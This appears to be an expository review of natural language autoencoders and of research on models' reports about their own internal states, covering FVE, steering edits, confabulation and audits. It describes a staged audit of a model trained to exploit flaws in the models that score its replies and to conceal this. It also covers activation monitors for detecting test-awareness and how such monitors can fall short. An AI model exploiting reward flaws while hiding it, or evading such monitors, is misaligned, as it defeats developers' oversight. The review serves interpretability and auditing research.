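1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
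2. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description and outputs a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this distance small.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

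where h̄ is the mean activation. If the reconstructor always output the mean, the FVE would be 0. An FVE of 0.7 means that the error is 30 per cent as large as that. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first ask Claude to imagine what a model reading the text would be "thinking about", and train both copies on the summaries it writes. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from this style. In some early runs without the initial training, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

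Part of the developers' evidence for NLAs comes from editing the descriptions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned both versions of the description back into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

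That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions made odd answers more common, and a random vector had less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the model may respond to the added vector as it would to a new instruction in the prompt. As in the dispute about dormant pathways, a vector that changes the output may not be part of how the model normally produces it. In the rhyming experiment, replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description had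 no effect on Opus 4.6.

NLAs have also helped in audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language, and its NLA descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began. This led the developers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In a staged audit, AI agents had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. The model's developers had taught it about a fictitious study of flaws in the models that score AI replies, then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the cause 12 to 15 per cent of the time, and agents without an NLA less than 3 per cent of the time.

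In the audit, some descriptions named the fictitious study although neither the prompts nor the NLA's training text mentioned it. This looks like evidence of privileged information, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held knowledge of the study. It might have mentioned the study without finding it in the activation, though the mention helps the auditor either way. To check whether the mention depended on the activation, researchers could give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still named the study.

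### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs often make false statements about the text. For Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of statements about a text's theme were true, 28 per cent of those about people or other named things, and 24 per cent of those about details, according to Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*

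Training does not necessarily correct such statements. Suppose a verbalizer swaps the words "dog" and "cat" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructed vectors and the FVE stay the same, but every statement about dogs or cats is now false. The objective only requires the two models to share a code. Only the initial training on summaries and the penalty for changing style encourage them to use words in their ordinary sense.

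Zhang and Turner tested this by training an NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on deliberately false summaries. This NLA reached a final FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one trained on ordinary summaries, but only 0.7 per cent of its statements were true of the text. For the ordinary NLA, 7.6 per cent were true, down from 21 per cent before reconstruction training began. The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. This may matter a great deal, because an NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

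Reconstruction training is better at removing useless statements. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. The demand disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it used up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another.

A statement can help identify an activation even if it is false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Another language model, given only the descriptions, picked the correct continuation of a text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. Yet 76 to 93 per cent of the statements in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, these unsupported or contradicted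 statements became more common as reconstruction improved, and so did writing errors.

The figure for unsupported statements is hard to interpret because it would also include privileged information. When Opus 4.6 wrongly treated an English speaker as Russian, the text didn't support a description that mentioned Russian, but the description was informative about the model. Other unsupported statements are errors. For a text that gives a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA supplied three different wrong names. Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates both whether each statement is true and whether it is grounded in the activation. A lucky guess by the verbalizer would be true but not grounded.

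Lek and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the reward. An ordinary reconstructor outputs a single vector, so it can't benefit from a description that narrows the possibilities without changing their average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Learning that it is horizontal rules out half the options, but the average of left and right is still zero. Their reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could equally well have come from "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" shows that it came from "right". This reward still doesn't directly depend on whether the description is true, but with it the share of unsupported or contradicted statements fell from 84 to 72 per cent for Qwen and from 78 to 61 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

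Statements about what an activation does are harder to check than statements about the text. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. A false account of the activation's purpose would then score just as well, as long as its wording didn't change the reconstructed vector. To test the stated purpose, someone would have to change the activation and see whether the model became blunter.

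Earlier results fit this distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. In 95.7 per cent of cases, Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

### Forming hypotheses and raising alarms

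Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes, treating them as hypotheses, and confirming them by other methods. An unfaithful tool could still be useful this way, since developers can check training data for untranslated responses whatever made them suspect the problem. Šekrst and Geld object that confirmation is hardest where people most want these tools. For instance, Anthropic uses NLAs to detect whether Claude privately suspects that it is being tested. The descriptions indicated such suspicion on 26 per cent of problems in a standard coding test but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected, but the rate would also fall if the activations encoded only how artificial the prompt looked and not a belief about being tested.

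In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped develop NLAs, tested whether NLAs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders help to explain ordinary behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. Opus was no more accurate with any of the three tools than with the conversation alone.

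The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where it was. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that staged audits are easier because narrow training leaves unusual content in the activations. In a staged audit, the auditor can look for concepts absent from the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt.

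They also reexamined the four published cases in which NLAs had suggested why a Claude model behaved as it did. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the argument for using NLAs to form hypotheses but doesn't refute it, because an investigator with a dozen reasonable guesses would still benefit from a tool that indicated which to check first.

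A verbalizer could also raise alarms while a model runs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that Anthropic's need for monitors that inspect activations directly has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people have less written reasoning to check. Like the misuse probes discussed earlier, such a monitor would not have to explain the model faithfully as long as its alarms were accurate. The compute required is an obstacle for NLAs, which write hundreds of tokens for each activation they describe.

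### Models' reports on their own states

A model can also be asked directly what it represents, but usually nobody knows the right answer to check its reply against. In 2025, Lindsey avoided this problem by adding vectors for known concepts to the activations of Claude models while asking them whether they noticed an injected thought. To get a vector for "bread", for example, a researcher can record the activations when the model is asked about bread and subtract the average for other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it almost never reported one when nothing had been injected.

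This is stronger evidence than the self-consistency tests of written explanations, which compare one output with another. The model often reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so in those cases it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Naming the concept is weaker evidence than noticing the injection, because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. Lindsey also checked whether injections made the models more inclined to say yes to any question. The injections did not make them say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

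In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the word's vector to the model's earlier activations, the model more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. This suggests that its answer depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. The experiment resembles one on people that Šekrst and Geld describe. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, the researchers secretly swapped the pictures, and many participants then explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

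In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained models to predict simple features of their own replies, such as the second character. These models were more accurate than other models trained on the same records of the first models' behaviour, though not on more complex tasks. But a model might succeed by working out its reply without writing it out, then answering the question about it, which is a different ability from observing a state it is already in.

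Song and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2025. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. Apparent self-knowledge could therefore come from knowledge that similar models share.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect either their own behaviour or each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Larger models trained this way might do better, but in the same paper a much larger Qwen model that had learned to predict its own behaviour did not clearly outperform Opus 4.8, which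 was given only the conversation.

These experiments suggest two conditions for privileged access. First, a model should report something about its internal state more accurately than an equally capable outsider with the same inputs, outputs and training evidence. Second, its report should change when researchers alter that state without changing the visible text. The comparisons between models address the first condition and Lindsey's experiments address the second, but none of the results described here meets both.

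Even a model that met both conditions might not be able to explain its behaviour, because an accurate report of what it encodes, like an accurate probe, would not show whether the model uses that information.
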